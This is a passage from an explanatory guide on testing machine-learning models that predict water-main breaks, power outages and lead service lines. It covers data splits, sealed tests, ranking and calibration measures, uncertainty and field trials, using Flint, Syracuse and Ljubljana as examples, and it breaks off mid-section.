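In a split by area, the developer holds out whole districts. This suits an agency that plans to use a model where it has no records, such as in a town that has just joined its network. Flint's lead-pipe modellers, for example, split homes by neighbourhood. For a utility with good records everywhere, the same test can underestimate how well the model will perform, because the model will rarely have to predict for a pipe with no records nearby.

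Ecologists have argued for years about how far this matters. They often measure, for example, the amount of wood in a forest at scattered points and use a model to map the places between. Nearby points tend to be alike, a pattern called spatial autocorrelation. Roberts and colleagues argued in 2017 that random splits therefore make models look more accurate than they are, and that analysts should hold out blocks of land instead. According to *Structure in your data can undermine your model validations*, an article on the website of the journal *Ecography*, a model can learn the spatial pattern in its training data through inputs that vary from place to place, and the usual checks on its errors will not reveal this. According to the same article, however, blocking can force a model to predict for conditions missing from its training data.

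In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) trained a model of forest biomass on an inventory of 11.8 million trees in central Africa. In a standard test, the model appeared to explain more than half of the variation in biomass. When they kept the test areas well away from the training areas, it had almost no predictive power.

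In *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied with an experiment in which they could calculate the true error. They treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, drew 500 sample points from it, trained a model on them and compared its predictions with the whole map. They repeated this 500 times for each of three ways of placing the points. Random cross-validation estimated the error almost correctly when the points were spread evenly or at random, but underestimated it when the points were clustered. Both spatial methods they tried overestimated the error in every case. One of them excluded all training points within 350 kilometres of a test point, although few places on an evenly sampled map are that far from a measurement.

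Wadoux and colleagues recommend testing on a probability sample, in which every place has a known chance of selection. Analysts can then estimate the map's error without bias, even if some test points fall beside training points. They also object that nobody has explained what it means to validate a model rather than a map. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) defends the distinction, which makes sense for pipes. A utility that scores its own 20,000 segments needs to know how accurate those scores are, while a company hoping to sell the model to other cities needs to know how it performs on independent data.

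Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, ask whether anyone can assess the quality of such maps, overall and at particular places. They had earlier proposed marking an "area of applicability", the part of a map where conditions resemble those in the training data. A test score is a poor guide to the model's error outside that area.

In *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) repeated the Amazon experiment with two more arrangements of points. They propose measuring how far each place on the map is from the nearest training point, then splitting the data so that test points are about as far from their nearest training points. This method estimated the error reliably except when the model had to predict for a separate region, where both it and spatial cross-validation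 were too optimistic. Linnenbrink had helped to develop the method, but its logic is persuasive and it explains the earlier disagreement. Roberts and Ploton were right about clustered data and new regions, while Wadoux was right about areas that measurements already cover well.

A utility can apply the same idea by measuring distances on a map. If it has inspected mains in three neighbourhoods, typically 50 metres apart, but most of its uninspected mains are two kilometres from the nearest inspected one, a random split would make the test much too easy, because the model would predict for mains only 50 metres from a known case. The held-out mains should be about two kilometres from the training ones. Sokolovsky and colleagues were in the opposite situation, because their fault records came from across the network on which their company would use the model. For that use, mixing neighbouring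 poles between the training and test sets was probably a smaller flaw than mixing years.

### Splits by asset or by event

A developer who splits by asset holds out all the records for some pipes, across every year. This resembles the situation of a utility that takes over a private water system and inherits mains without a break log. The test is too hard for mains the utility already owns, because their past breaks would be available to the model. It is also too easy, because the held-out mains went through the same winters as the mains in the training data.

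Storm-damage data should be split by storm, because a single storm can produce hundreds of rows, one for each county it hits. Essus, Vatsavai and Rachunok (2026), in *Data Leakage Inflates Generalizability of Power Outage Prediction Models*, measured how much the choice of split matters. Most outage models help electricity companies send out repair crews rather than plan infrastructure, but researchers also use them to project long-term risk in a changing climate.

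Essus and colleagues used outage records from 13 US East Coast states between 2018 and 2023. They kept the 28 dates on which at least 40 counties had abnormally many customers without power. Six of the dates had hurricanes and eight had winter storms; most of the rest probably had thunderstorms and tornadoes. A model made of many decision trees predicted how many customers would lose power in each county on each date.

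They tested the model in three ways. They held out a random 20% of the data, repeating this 20 times; they held out each state in turn; and they held out each date in turn. They also compared three sets of inputs: weather data, the same data with tree density added, and the output of Prithvi WxC, a large weather model from NASA and IBM. The table gives the mean absolute error, which is the average gap between the predicted and actual numbers of customers without power in a county:

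| Inputs | Random split | Unseen state | Unseen date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 1,807 | 2,186 | 2,766 |
| Weather and tree density | 1,796 | 2,235 | 2,675 |
| Prithvi WxC | 1,720 | 2,530 | 3,347 |

With weather inputs alone, the error was 21% higher for an unseen state and 53% higher for an unseen date than in the random split. Of the three inputs compared, Prithvi WxC had the lowest error in the random split but the highest on unseen dates, so a company that relied on the random split would have chosen the least accurate one for its next storm.

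The error rose for unseen states mostly because a model without data from a state has trouble estimating how many customers its counties contain. When Essus and colleagues predicted the percentage of customers without power rather than the number, the error with weather inputs was 6.0 percentage points in the random split and 6.1 for an unseen state. It still rose to 7.8 points for an unseen date, so new storms were harder to predict even with this target.

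Essus and colleagues also report that their models often failed to beat a simple null model, and conclude that outage models trained on public data offer limited and uncertain operational value. The comparison is biased against the models because the null model predicted the average of the data in each test, and the average number of customers who lose power in a storm is known only afterwards. If earlier storms cut off an average of 2,000 customers per county and the next cuts off 8,000, this null model predicts 8,000, while a baseline that could be used before the storm would predict 2,000.

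A model that loses to such a null model provides little information beyond the storm's overall size, for example about which counties will suffer most. It may still be as good as the methods a company could actually use. A fair test would compare the models with the average of earlier storms, which some of them might beat. The rise in error between the random split and unseen dates does not depend on the null model, so that finding still holds.

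Other features of the study made the task easier than real forecasting. The weather data were reconstructions of what had happened, whereas a company preparing for a storm has only a forecast. When Essus and colleagues held out a storm from 2018, they trained on storms from as late as 2023. Two of their dates, 20 and 22 June 2019, were close enough that they may have shared a weather system. An electricity company could avoid the last two problems by training only on earlier storms and grouping neighbouring dates.

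### Tests on an unseen utility

The strictest split holds out all of one organisation's data. This resembles the purchase of a ready-made model, where the buyer may use different materials, define a break differently and keep its records in another language.

Laven (2024), in *Practical Application of Machine Learning to Water Pipe Failure Prediction*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Waterloo, combined data from six utilities in Canada, the United States, the Netherlands and Singapore. The data covered 581,974 pipe segments and 153,868 breaks, or just over 10 million rows of one segment in one year. Laven tried four splits on records from 2010 to 2014. In each, he ranked the segments by predicted risk and counted the share of breaks that fell on the top 10%, a form of capture rate:

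| Split | Training data | Share of breaks on the top 10% of segments |
|---|---|---|
| Random | All six utilities, same years as the test | 56% |
| By date | All six utilities, earlier years | 52% |
| By date, one utility | The same utility, earlier years | 54% |
| By date, unseen utility | The other five utilities, earlier years | 42% |

Splitting by date lowered the score by four percentage points, much less than in the outage study. Pipes change slowly, and Laven's test years came right after his training years, while one storm may have little in common with the last. Testing on an unseen utility lowered the score by another ten points. On these figures, a utility with a long record of pipe breaks would have done better to train a model on its own data than to borrow one.

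Laven then tried to close the gap. Part of it arose because utilities record the same material under different names, such as "GG" in Dutch records and "CI" or "cast iron" in others. His final model replaces each label with statistics about the pipes that carry it, such as their average diameter, year of installation and rate of breaks. He held out the last seven years of each utility's data and predicted breaks over five years. For a utility the model had not been trained on, the share of breaks on the top 10% of segments rose from 42% to 51%, about the same as the 50% for models trained on each utility's own data. A model trained on all six utilities reached 58%.

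The 51% applies only to a utility that already has a break log. Laven kept each test utility's data out of the central model's training, but used that utility's earlier breaks to calculate the statistics for its labels and to adjust the final probabilities. The result is therefore encouraging for a utility that has records but no one to build a model.

Some of the test data had also been used for tuning. Laven chose the final model's settings mainly from his experiments on 2010 to 2014. Toronto's records end in 2014, so its final test reused years from those experiments. The effect is probably small, because he chose only a few settings. Six utilities are also a small sample. In the first set of tests on unseen utilities, the share of breaks on the top 10% ranged from 33% in Toronto to 59% in neighbouring Peel, and a seventh utility could fall outside that range.

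### Sealed tests

All of these splits depend on developers not looking at the held-out data. In a sealed test, the utility keeps the outcomes, so developers cannot see them. Kapoor and Narayanan note that in prediction competitions, an impartial third party withholds the test data from contestants until the competition ends. In most research, however, the person building the model has the whole dataset from the start.

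For its final test, the invented utility could withhold each year's breaks until a vendor had submitted its list for that year. It would give the vendor the register and break log as they stood at the end of 2020, and the vendor would return a list of 400 segments for 2021. The utility would file that list, then release the 2021 breaks and ask for a list for 2022, and so on to 2025. The vendor could improve the model between rounds, as it would in real use. Someone outside the project would count the breaks on each list and on the lists from the baseline rules.

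A vendor can get information about the held-out breaks in several ways. If the utility sends its current pipe register, the new pipes in it show which old ones the utility has replaced, often because they broke. A vendor that has worked for the utility before may already have records of the later breaks. If the utility lets a vendor submit ten lists for the same year and reports the score for each, the vendor can use the scores to tune its model to the held-out data without having the data.

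Bangkok's water utility took part in a test of this kind in 2021, according to Water Online's *Fracta AI Predicts Water Main Failures For Bangkok's Waterworks Authority*. The model had to predict where three years of breaks would occur without access to the records of them. The test compared its ranking with the utility's own priorities and with a conventional model based on age. Those are sensible baselines, and the utility already held most of the data. But the account comes from Fracta, which is promoting the model, so it is better evidence that a large utility can arrange such a trial than that the model works. Hiding records from a model is also easier than hiding them from the people who build it, so a utility considering a similar offer should hold the records and score the predictions itself.

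## Measuring what the budget buys

Suppose the invented utility has finished the first round of its sealed test. In 2021, 200 segments broke. The vendor's list of 400 segments included 30 of them, and a list of the 400 oldest segments included 14. Three measures turn these counts into rates:

hit rate = breaks caught ÷ segments selected

capture rate = breaks caught ÷ all breaks

lift = capture rate ÷ share of segments selected

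A list catches a break if it includes the segment that broke.

| | Model | Oldest first | Random list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks caught | 30 | 14 | 4 |
| Hit rate | 7.5% | 3.5% | 1% |
| Capture rate | 15% | 7% | 2% |
| Lift | 7.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Renewal cost per break caught | $1.2 million | $2.6 million | $9 million |

Machine-learning papers call the hit rate precision and the capture rate recall or sensitivity. Even a perfect list would have a hit rate of only 50%, because the utility renews twice as many segments as break in a year, so 7.5% is not as poor as it may sound. The 370 renewals that prevented no break that year are not necessarily wasted, since some of those pipes would have broken soon afterwards. Dividing the cost per renewal by the hit rate gives the cost per break caught. Flint could similarly work out what it spent for each lead pipe it replaced.

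These measures are suited to choosing which segments to renew within a fixed budget, where only the order of the segments matters. The utility will renew 400 segments whether the model gives the last one a 3% chance of breaking or a 30% chance.

The cutoff in the test should match the budget. Laven recommends lift at 10% as a standard measure for pipe models. That would suit the utility's next five years of renewals, which will cover 2,000 segments, but next year's list covers only 2% of the segments. Lifts at different cutoffs are also not comparable, because lift cannot exceed 10 on a list of 10% of the segments but could reach 50 on a list of 2%.

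Competing lists should also have the same total cost. A long segment has more places to break and costs more to replace. Laven's model had a lift of about 5.1 across all pipes, but an average of only 3.75 among pipes of similar length. If a list contains mostly long segments, replacing 400 of them will cost more than $36 million, so the utility should end each list where its total cost reaches the budget.

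A test in Syracuse, New York, shows how much the baseline matters. Kumar, Rizvi and colleagues (2018), in *Using Machine Learning to Assess the Risk*, predicted which of the city's 5,263 blocks would have a water main break within three years. They scored each method on its top 52 blocks, the number the city could afford to renew in that time. Of the blocks the model chose, 62% (about 32) had breaks, compared with 10% (about 5) for pipe age and 8% for a random choice. But a rule based on past breaks reached 48% (about 25).

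The invented utility's statement of intended use requires the model to beat the better of two baselines by ten breaks a year, so a lead of 16 over the oldest-first rule is not enough by itself. If a past-breaks rule did as well relative to the model as it did in Syracuse, it would catch about 23 breaks, seven fewer than the model. If that gap held over all five test years, the utility would reject the model.

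### The area under the curve

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC, measures how well a model ranks all the assets, not just those at the top. The curve plots the capture rate against the share of sound assets selected, for every possible cutoff. The area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly chosen segment that broke has a higher score than a randomly chosen one that did not:

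AUC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

Each pair contains one broken and one unbroken segment, so the utility has 200 × 19,800, or 3.96 million, pairs. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The measure is useful for screening models before anyone knows the budget, but the order within most pairs does not affect which segments are renewed. A vendor could raise the AUC by sorting the segments between 5,000th and 15,000th place more accurately, and the utility would still renew the same 400.

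Laven's model had an AUC of 0.796 in both Toronto and Singapore. When he applied one cutoff to six utilities together, selecting about a tenth of all their pipes, the capture rate (the share of failures that were among the selected pipes) was 81% in Toronto and 7% in Singapore. Toronto's pipes broke far more often, so many more of them passed the cutoff. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, was 65% in Toronto and 99% in Singapore, even though the model missed nearly every failure in Singapore. With a separate cutoff for each city, selecting about a tenth of its own pipes, the capture rate was 34% in both. The hit rate (the share of selected pipes that failed) was 26% in Toronto and 4% in Singapore, because failures were rarer in Singapore.

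Researchers disagree about how to summarise performance when failures are rare. Sokolovsky and colleagues also report the area under a curve of hit rate against capture rate, which they consider more sensitive to rare failures. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) rejects arguments of this kind because the second area has no clear interpretation and changes with how common the outcome is. A utility with a fixed budget needs only the hit rate and capture rate at the point on the curve that its budget allows, not either area.

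Van Calster and colleagues also warn against hit rates, capture rates and similar measures at a fixed probability cutoff, because a model with the wrong probabilities can outscore one with the right ones. This objection does not apply when the budget fixes the number of segments selected, because no list of 400 can capture more breaks, on average, than the 400 segments with the highest true break probabilities.

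### High scores and a 13% hit rate

Kozelj and Abert Fernández (2025), in *Predicting Water Distribution Pipe Failures Using Machine Learning and Cross-Infrastructure Data*, modelled 52,605 pipe sections in Ljubljana, Slovenia. They reported an AUC of 0.91, an accuracy of 0.875 and a recall of 0.775. They also reported an F1 score of 0.226. F1 combines the hit rate H and the capture rate R:

F1 = 2HR ÷ (H + R)

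Rearranging the formula gives the hit rate:

H = (F1 × R) ÷ (2R − F1) = (0.2261 × 0.775) ÷ (1.55 − 0.2261) = 0.132

About 13% of the sections the model flagged had failed. Kozelj and Abert Fernández give this figure in their results but not in their abstract, which includes the other four figures.

The number of sections the model flagged can be calculated from its accuracy. Let f be the share of sections that failed. The model caught 0.775f and missed 0.225f. At a hit rate of 13.2%, it also raised about 5.08f false alarms. The missed failures and false alarms together make up the 12.5% of predictions that were wrong, so 5.3f = 0.125 and f is about 2.4%. In round numbers, 1,240 sections failed, and the model flagged 7,260, of which 960 had failed and 6,300 had not. A program that predicted "no failure" for every section would have been 97.6% accurate, ten points better than the model.

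The model flags 14% of the sections and catches 77.5% of the failures, a lift of 5.6 over random selection. But a city that renewed 1% of its network a year would need about 14 years to replace everything on the list. A planner needs the capture rate for the top 1% or 2%, which Kozelj and Abert Fernández do not report. They also split the sections at random and counted any failure between 2010 and 2025, so the lift does not show how well the model forecasts failures.

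A model with an AUC of 0.91 can have a much higher hit rate. Van Calster and colleagues tested a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, and its AUC was also 0.91. At the cutoff they used, 414 of the 578 women it flagged had a malignant tumour, a hit rate of 72%. Nearly half of all the women in that study had a malignant tumour, whereas only 2.4% of Ljubljana's pipe sections had failed.

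### When the probabilities have to be right

An agency deciding how much to spend, rather than where, has to compare the cost of the work with the harm it would prevent. This requires accurate probabilities as well as a good ranking. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 5% of the segments it gives a 5% chance of breaking will break.

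The simplest check is the ratio of observed to expected breaks:

O/E = number of breaks ÷ sum of the predicted probabilities

A ratio below 1 means that the model predicts too many breaks. The ovarian tumour model had a ratio of 1.23, so there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted, despite its excellent ranking. Even when the ratio is 1, the probabilities can be too high for some pipes and too low for others, because the errors cancel out. A calibration plot can reveal these errors. To make one, the analyst groups the segments by predicted probability and plots each group's average prediction against the share that broke.

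The Brier score measures ranking and calibration together:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of segments, pᵢ is the predicted probability for segment i, and yᵢ is 1 if it broke and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, but the score is hard to interpret when failures are rare. If the utility gave every segment a 1% chance, it would score 0.0099. If its model correctly gave the 400 listed segments a 7.5% chance each and the others about 0.9%, the score would improve by less than 1%, to 0.0098, although the list would contain more than seven times as many breaks as a random list of the same length. The Brier score is therefore better for comparing models on the same data than for judging whether one is good enough.

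Now suppose that the vendor, worried that breaks are rare, had counted each one 50 times in training. In theory this multiplies the odds of a break, p ÷ (1 − p), by 50. A 7.5% chance becomes 80%, and a 0.9% chance becomes about 30%. The order of the segments is unchanged, so the hit rate, capture rate, lift and AUC are too. The business case for the renewals is very different:

| | Correct probabilities | Inflated probabilities |
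|---|---|---|
| Breaks predicted on the 400 segments | 30 | 321 |
| Harm avoided per year, at $20,000 a break | $600,000 | $6.4 million |
| Years for $36 million of renewals to pay for themselves | 60 | Under 6 |

A board that saw only the second column might double the budget. Adding up the inflated model's predictions would expose the error, because they total about 6,300 breaks a year in a network that has 200. The ratio of observed to expected breaks would be 0.03.

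Developers do weight or copy rare failures in this way. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested three such corrections on records of 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, a fifth of them malignant. The AUC stayed at 0.79 to 0.80 with or without a correction, but the corrected models greatly overestimated the risk. Simulations with outcomes as rare as 1% gave similar results. The corrected models caught more cancers at the usual 50% cutoff, but lowering the cutoff on an uncorrected model worked about as well. These experiments used logistic regression, but the effect on the odds is in principle the same for decision trees.

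Kozelj and Abert Fernández gave failures a weight of 50. As evidence of good calibration they cite a log loss of 0.25. Log loss is another measure on which lower is better:

log loss = −(1/N) × Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Giving every section the same 2.4% chance would score about 0.11, so the model's probabilities were worse than a constant guess. The paper's map labels scores from 0.8 to 1 as "high risk or virtual certainty", but if the weighting had its full theoretical effect, a score of 0.8 corresponds to a chance of only about 7% over the whole period.

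The fault is fairly easy to repair. Laven also gave failures extra weight, but then adjusted the probabilities to match observed failure rates. The adjustment cut log loss from 0.377 to 0.117 and hardly changed the AUC or lift. Measured calibration error fell to exactly zero, but Laven notes that this was inevitable because he adjusted and checked the probabilities on the same groups. His forecasts of total breaks are better evidence. He added up the expected breaks for each group of pipes with the same utility, material and diameter. The totals were off by an average of 18 breaks over five years, compared with 26 when he assumed each group would have as many breaks as in the previous five years.

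Calibration also matters when an agency has no fixed budget and treats every asset that seems worth treating. Suppose a $500 inspection always detects a coming break and saves $10,000. It is worth inspecting any segment with a chance above 5%. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure called net benefit for such decisions:

net benefit = (true alarms ÷ N) − (false alarms ÷ N) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The cutoff t is 5%, so one true alarm offsets 19 false ones. With correct probabilities, the utility would inspect 400 segments, spending $200,000 to save $300,000. With the inflated probabilities, every segment would pass the cutoff, so the utility would spend $10 million to save $2 million, and the net benefit would be negative.

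Many developers do not check calibration. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review in which a ranking measure was reported for 63% of models and a calibration measure for only 36%. Sokolovsky and colleagues convert their scores into yearly failure probabilities for planners but report only how well the scores rank the assets.

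### How much 30 breaks can prove

The model's capture rate of 15% comes from a single year. If each break were an independent event, the usual 95% interval would be

0.15 ± 1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 200) = 0.15 ± 0.05

or roughly 10% to 20%. The lift could then be anywhere from 5 to 10. A vendor who reports it as 7.53 is claiming too much precision, a fault that wildfire risk scores can share.

However, breaks are not independent. In Syracuse they are most frequent in winter, and several sometimes happen on one day. Kumar and colleagues also found small local clusters of breaks, often on a single main. Suppose a cold spell breaks 40 shallow cast-iron mains in one week. Whether a model catches many of these breaks or almost none depends on how highly it ranks mains of that type, so the 40 breaks are closer to one test of the model than to 40 separate tests.

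If breaks come in clusters of m, and results within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the estimated capture rate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With clusters of five and a correlation of 0.25, the variance doubles and the interval widens to about 8% to 22%. An analyst who does not know the correlation can use the bootstrap, drawing many random samples from the data, with repeats, and recalculating the capture rate each time. The analyst should draw whole weeks rather than single breaks, so that breaks from the same cold spell stay together. Even this gives little information about how the model would perform in a different kind of winter.

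It would be a mistake to compare the two methods by checking whether their separate intervals overlap. Both lists faced the same breaks in the same weather, so the analyst should sort the breaks by which list caught them:

| | Oldest-first list caught it | Oldest-first list missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model caught it | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Model missed it | 8 | 162 | 170 |
| Total | 14 | 186 | 200 |

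The 6 breaks that both lists caught and the 162 that both missed do not help to separate the methods. The evidence is in the other 32, which split 24 to 8. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in a hundred tests. The 95% interval for the model's lead is

(24 − 8) ± 1.96 × √(24 + 8 − (24 − 8)² ÷ 200) = 16 ± 11

or about 5 to 27 breaks. The model is very probably better than the oldest-first rule, but one year cannot show that it is better by the required ten. Clustering widens this interval too, and the bootstrap can allow for it if the analyst calculates the difference between the lists in each sample.

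### Weighting breaks by their consequences

The capture rate counts a flooded hospital and a wet verge equally. A weighted version counts the harm:

weighted capture rate = harm from breaks caught ÷ harm from all breaks

Suppose 190 of the utility's breaks did $20,000 of harm each and the other ten did $200,000 each:

| | Ordinary breaks | Serious breaks | Total harm | Weighted capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
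| All breaks | 190 | 10 | $5.8 million | |
| Caught by the model | 29 | 1 | $0.78 million | 13% |
| Caught by the oldest-first rule | 10 | 4 | $1 million | 17% |

By this measure the old rule does better, even though it caught fewer than half as many breaks. But its advantage comes from three serious breaks, which could easily be luck. The utility should report both capture rates and combine several years of data before it relies on the weighted rate.

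If serious breaks matter most, the model's list should account for harm from the start. The utility can rank segments by the probability of a break times the harm it would do, but calibration then matters even within a fixed budget. Suppose a street main has an 8% chance of a break that would do $20,000 of harm, and a hospital main has a 1% chance of one that would do $100,000. The expected harm is $1,600 for the street main and $1,000 for the hospital main. If the vendor's training multiplies the odds of both by 50, the estimated chances rise to 81% and 34%, and the expected harm to about $16,000 and $34,000, which wrongly ranks the hospital main first.

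The harm values, like the margin of ten breaks, should be set before the test. Scores from 0 to 5, like those in Vishwakarma's models, first need converting to a unit of harm, because a 4 may be far more than twice as bad as a 2. Measuring harm as property damage in dollars gives more weight to streets with expensive houses, while measuring it in hours without water counts each household equally.

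### Comparing neighbourhoods

An overall capture rate can hide a district that the model serves badly, such as an older or poorer one with worse records. In Syracuse, the digital map gave the age, diameter and material of only 2% of the mains. Kumar and colleagues estimated when many pipes were laid from old property-tax records, and assumed that those laid before 1920 were cast iron. These guesses may be more accurate in some neighbourhoods than in others.

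Poor records do not always lead to poor predictions, though. Laven's model ranked pipes of unknown material better than it ranked cast-iron ones. A utility therefore has to measure the difference. Suppose the invented utility divides its network into two halves:

| | East | West |
|---|---|---|
| Segments | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Logged breaks | 130 | 70 |
| Segments on the model's list | 300 | 100 |
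| Logged breaks caught | 25 | 5 |
| Capture rate | 19% | 7% |
| Hit rate | 8.3% | 5% |

The gap in capture rates is 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 21 if the breaks are independent. The gap has at least three possible explanations. The model may be worse at ranking pipes in the west. The western pipes may be sounder, in which case fewer of them belong on the list, as with Singapore's pipes under the common cutoff. Or western crews may log a smaller share of their breaks.

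To test the first explanation, the utility can select the top 2% of segments within each half and compare the capture rates again. If the rates are now similar, the model ranks pipes about equally well within each half, and the gap comes from the level of risk it assigns to western pipes.

To decide between the other two explanations, the utility needs evidence from outside the break log. Van Calster and colleagues suggest a separate calibration plot for each group, which is good practice but would not detect missing breaks, because the model learned from the same incomplete log. The utility could compare the log with emergency calls, contractors' invoices and permits to open the street. If these showed that western crews had logged only half their breaks, the 100 western segments on the list probably had about ten breaks rather than five. Their hit rate would then be 10%, higher than in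 the east, and the utility would be spending too little in the west.

Comparing many small neighbourhoods can easily produce false alarms. If the utility's 200 breaks were split evenly among 20 neighbourhoods, each would have ten. If the model's true capture rate were 15% everywhere, it would still miss all ten breaks in about one neighbourhood in five by chance alone. Combining neighbourhoods into a few groups, for example by household income or quality of records, and adding up all five test years reduces this risk. *Fairness metrics in clinical predictive AI* (2025), a review of 41 medical studies, lists 62 measures of fairness and names lack of attention to uncertainty as one of their weaknesses.

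## Checking predictions by digging and inspecting

Held-out records have the same gaps as the log they come from, such as breaks that crews never recorded. They also contain nothing about pipes that nobody dug up, or about how engineers would respond to a new list. To learn this, the utility has to collect new evidence in the field.

### Running a model without acting on it

In a shadow run, an agency records a model's predictions but keeps choosing work by its old method. Each December the invented utility would file the model's list of 400 segments, renew the 400 oldest segments as usual, and count the next year's breaks on the model's list. Information about those breaks cannot leak into the predictions because the breaks have not happened when the list is filed. The run also uses data as they arrive, so it would expose delays such as work orders reaching the model three weeks after the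 December deadline.

The utility learns nothing about segments on both lists, because it replaces them. If the model would catch 16 more breaks a year than the oldest-first rule, as it did in the first round of the sealed test, a one-year shadow run would also allow about 16 breaks that the utility could have prevented by using the model.

Kumar and colleagues used data up to the end of 2015 to predict which 52 city blocks in Syracuse were most likely to have a water main break between 2016 and 2018. Those blocks had 33 breaks in the first two years. The city has about 200 breaks a year on 5,263 blocks, so 52 average blocks would have had about four in that time.

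The 33 breaks in the field trial are not directly comparable with the 32 blocks that the model got right in its test on old records. The test counted blocks with at least one break, whereas the field trial counted every break, so a main that burst five times counted five times. The number of blocks with a break may have been well below 33. Kumar and colleagues also give no field results for the past-breaks rule, which came closest to matching the model on old records.

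During the trial, Syracuse also placed leak sensors on high-scoring mains, which may have led crews to find more failures there than elsewhere. It used the scores to help choose streets for joint projects that renewed the road, the water main and other utilities together, which would have prevented some breaks. Kumar and colleagues do not estimate either effect. They write that such joint projects have saved the city more than $1.2 million, but do not show the calculation. The trial is good evidence that the model identifies blocks prone to breaks, but not that it does so better than a count of past breaks would. An agency could get a cleaner result by keeping the list of high-scoring mains from its crews until the trial ends, unless it reveals an urgent danger.

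### Pilots and random samples

In a pilot, an agency acts on the model's predictions on a small scale, perhaps in one district for one season. This shows what the work costs, how often crews cannot reach a pipe and whether engineers follow the model's list. It shows much less about accuracy if the agency digs only where the model predicts a problem.

Suppose a town has 10,000 service lines and its model predicts lead in 2,000 of them. Crews dig up all 2,000 and find lead in 1,600, a hit rate of 80%. The town doesn't know how many lead lines the model missed, because the other 8,000 haven't been inspected. This is the problem of selective labels, and a random verification sample lets the town estimate the number missed. Crews inspect 200 of the 8,000 lines, chosen at random, and find lead in four, or 2%. That suggests the model missed about 160 lead lines, with a 95% interval of roughly 40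 to 400. The model's capture rate, the share of all lead lines it identified, is therefore about 91% (1,600 ÷ 1,760), with a range of 80% to 98%.

Random digging is most useful for conditions that stay hidden, such as lead, corrosion and slow leaks. The utility can learn much the same about bursts by waiting, if its crews log every break.

### Randomised comparisons

An agency can also choose at random where to apply the model. A town could split its network into 40 small districts, use the model to choose digs in 20 randomly selected districts, and use the old rule in the rest. Random selection would make the two sets of districts similar on average, so a large difference in hit rate would probably be due to the method of choosing digs.

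A lottery can also measure how much a repair helps, which neither old records nor a shadow run can show directly. Suppose the invented utility's 400 highest-ranked segments would have 30 breaks next year if left alone, and the next 400 would have 20. The utility cannot afford to renew all 800, so it renews 400 of them at random. The segments it leaves alone should have about 25 breaks, while the new pipes, at a 0.5% chance each, should have about two. The difference estimates how many breaks renewal prevents. The experiment would lead to about five more breaks in the first year than renewing the top 400.

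### Flint's search for lead pipes

Flint, Michigan, is the best-known case of a city using a model to decide where to dig. In April 2014 it began taking its water from the Flint River to save money, and officials failed to treat the water to prevent corrosion. Lead from old service lines got into the drinking water for nearly two years. The state and federal governments then provided more than $125 million to replace the lines, but nobody knew which homes had lead lines.

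The city's records were unreliable. Officials found handwritten index cards and marked-up maps, which volunteers and students digitised. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018), the modellers' own account, compares these records with what crews and inspectors later saw. Of 1,489 lines recorded as copper, 355 (24%) had lead in the section under the street. So did 1,822 (90%) of the 2,034 lines with no recorded material. The homes checked were not a random sample of the city.

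In a pilot in March 2016, digs found that 33 of 36 homes had a hazardous line, meaning one made at least partly of lead or galvanised steel. In the next phase, 165 of 171 digs (96%) found lead under the street, although the city's records had suggested that only 40% of those homes had any. These results could not show how common lead was across the city's 55,893 properties, because officials had chosen homes with high lead readings in the water or with residents at special risk, such as young children, and most of the homes were in three neighbourhoods.

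The modellers therefore asked for a cheaper way to collect more representative data. A truck that loosens soil with a jet of water and sucks it up was used to expose pipes for as little as $250 each, whereas a full excavation cost $2,500 even if the pipe turned out to be copper. The truck could not get through pavement, so 20% to 25% of its attempts failed. The modellers could largely choose which homes to inspect, and they picked some as representative samples and others because they were of particular interest.

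The model used many small decision trees to estimate each home's chance of having a hazardous line. A home's age, value and location were the most informative inputs. The modellers also kept the city's faulty records as an input, because even unreliable records can improve a prediction. A second layer adjusted for differences between voting precincts. This layer moved estimates closer to the city average in precincts with few digs.

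*Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) explains that the modellers split their data by neighbourhood because contractors worked through groups of neighbouring homes. However, the 91.6% accuracy in the 2018 paper was measured on a random quarter of the homes, so it may be too high for neighbourhoods that crews had not yet reached.

By the end of September 2017, crews had identified the pipes at about 6,500 homes and replaced more than 4,400 hazardous lines. About 81% of replacement visits had found a hazardous line, but this figure reflects the whole programme more than the model. Abernethy and colleagues say that their model had less influence on replacement visits than on inspections, because choosing homes for replacement was politically and logistically harder.

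In 2018 the city handed the work to an international engineering firm, which set the model's recommendations aside. Only 15% of that year's digs found a hazardous line. The table shows the five precincts where the firm dug most, with predictions from models trained on data from before 2018:

| Precinct | Digs in 2018 | Predicted hit rate | Actual hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 417 | 14% | 0% |
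| 10 | 346 | 20% | 3% |
| 48 | 318 | 35% | 35% |
| 22 | 267 | 5% | 0% |
| 9 | 217 | 23% | 5% |

In the five precincts where the model predicted the most lead, the firm dug only 74 times and found lead nearly every time. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a campaign group that had already sued the city over its water, took further legal action, and in 2019 the city had to start using the model again. According to Webb and colleagues, the hit rate then recovered almost to its earlier level.

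### What a low hit rate costs

Webb and colleagues calculate the cost of replacing N lead lines at a hit rate of r:

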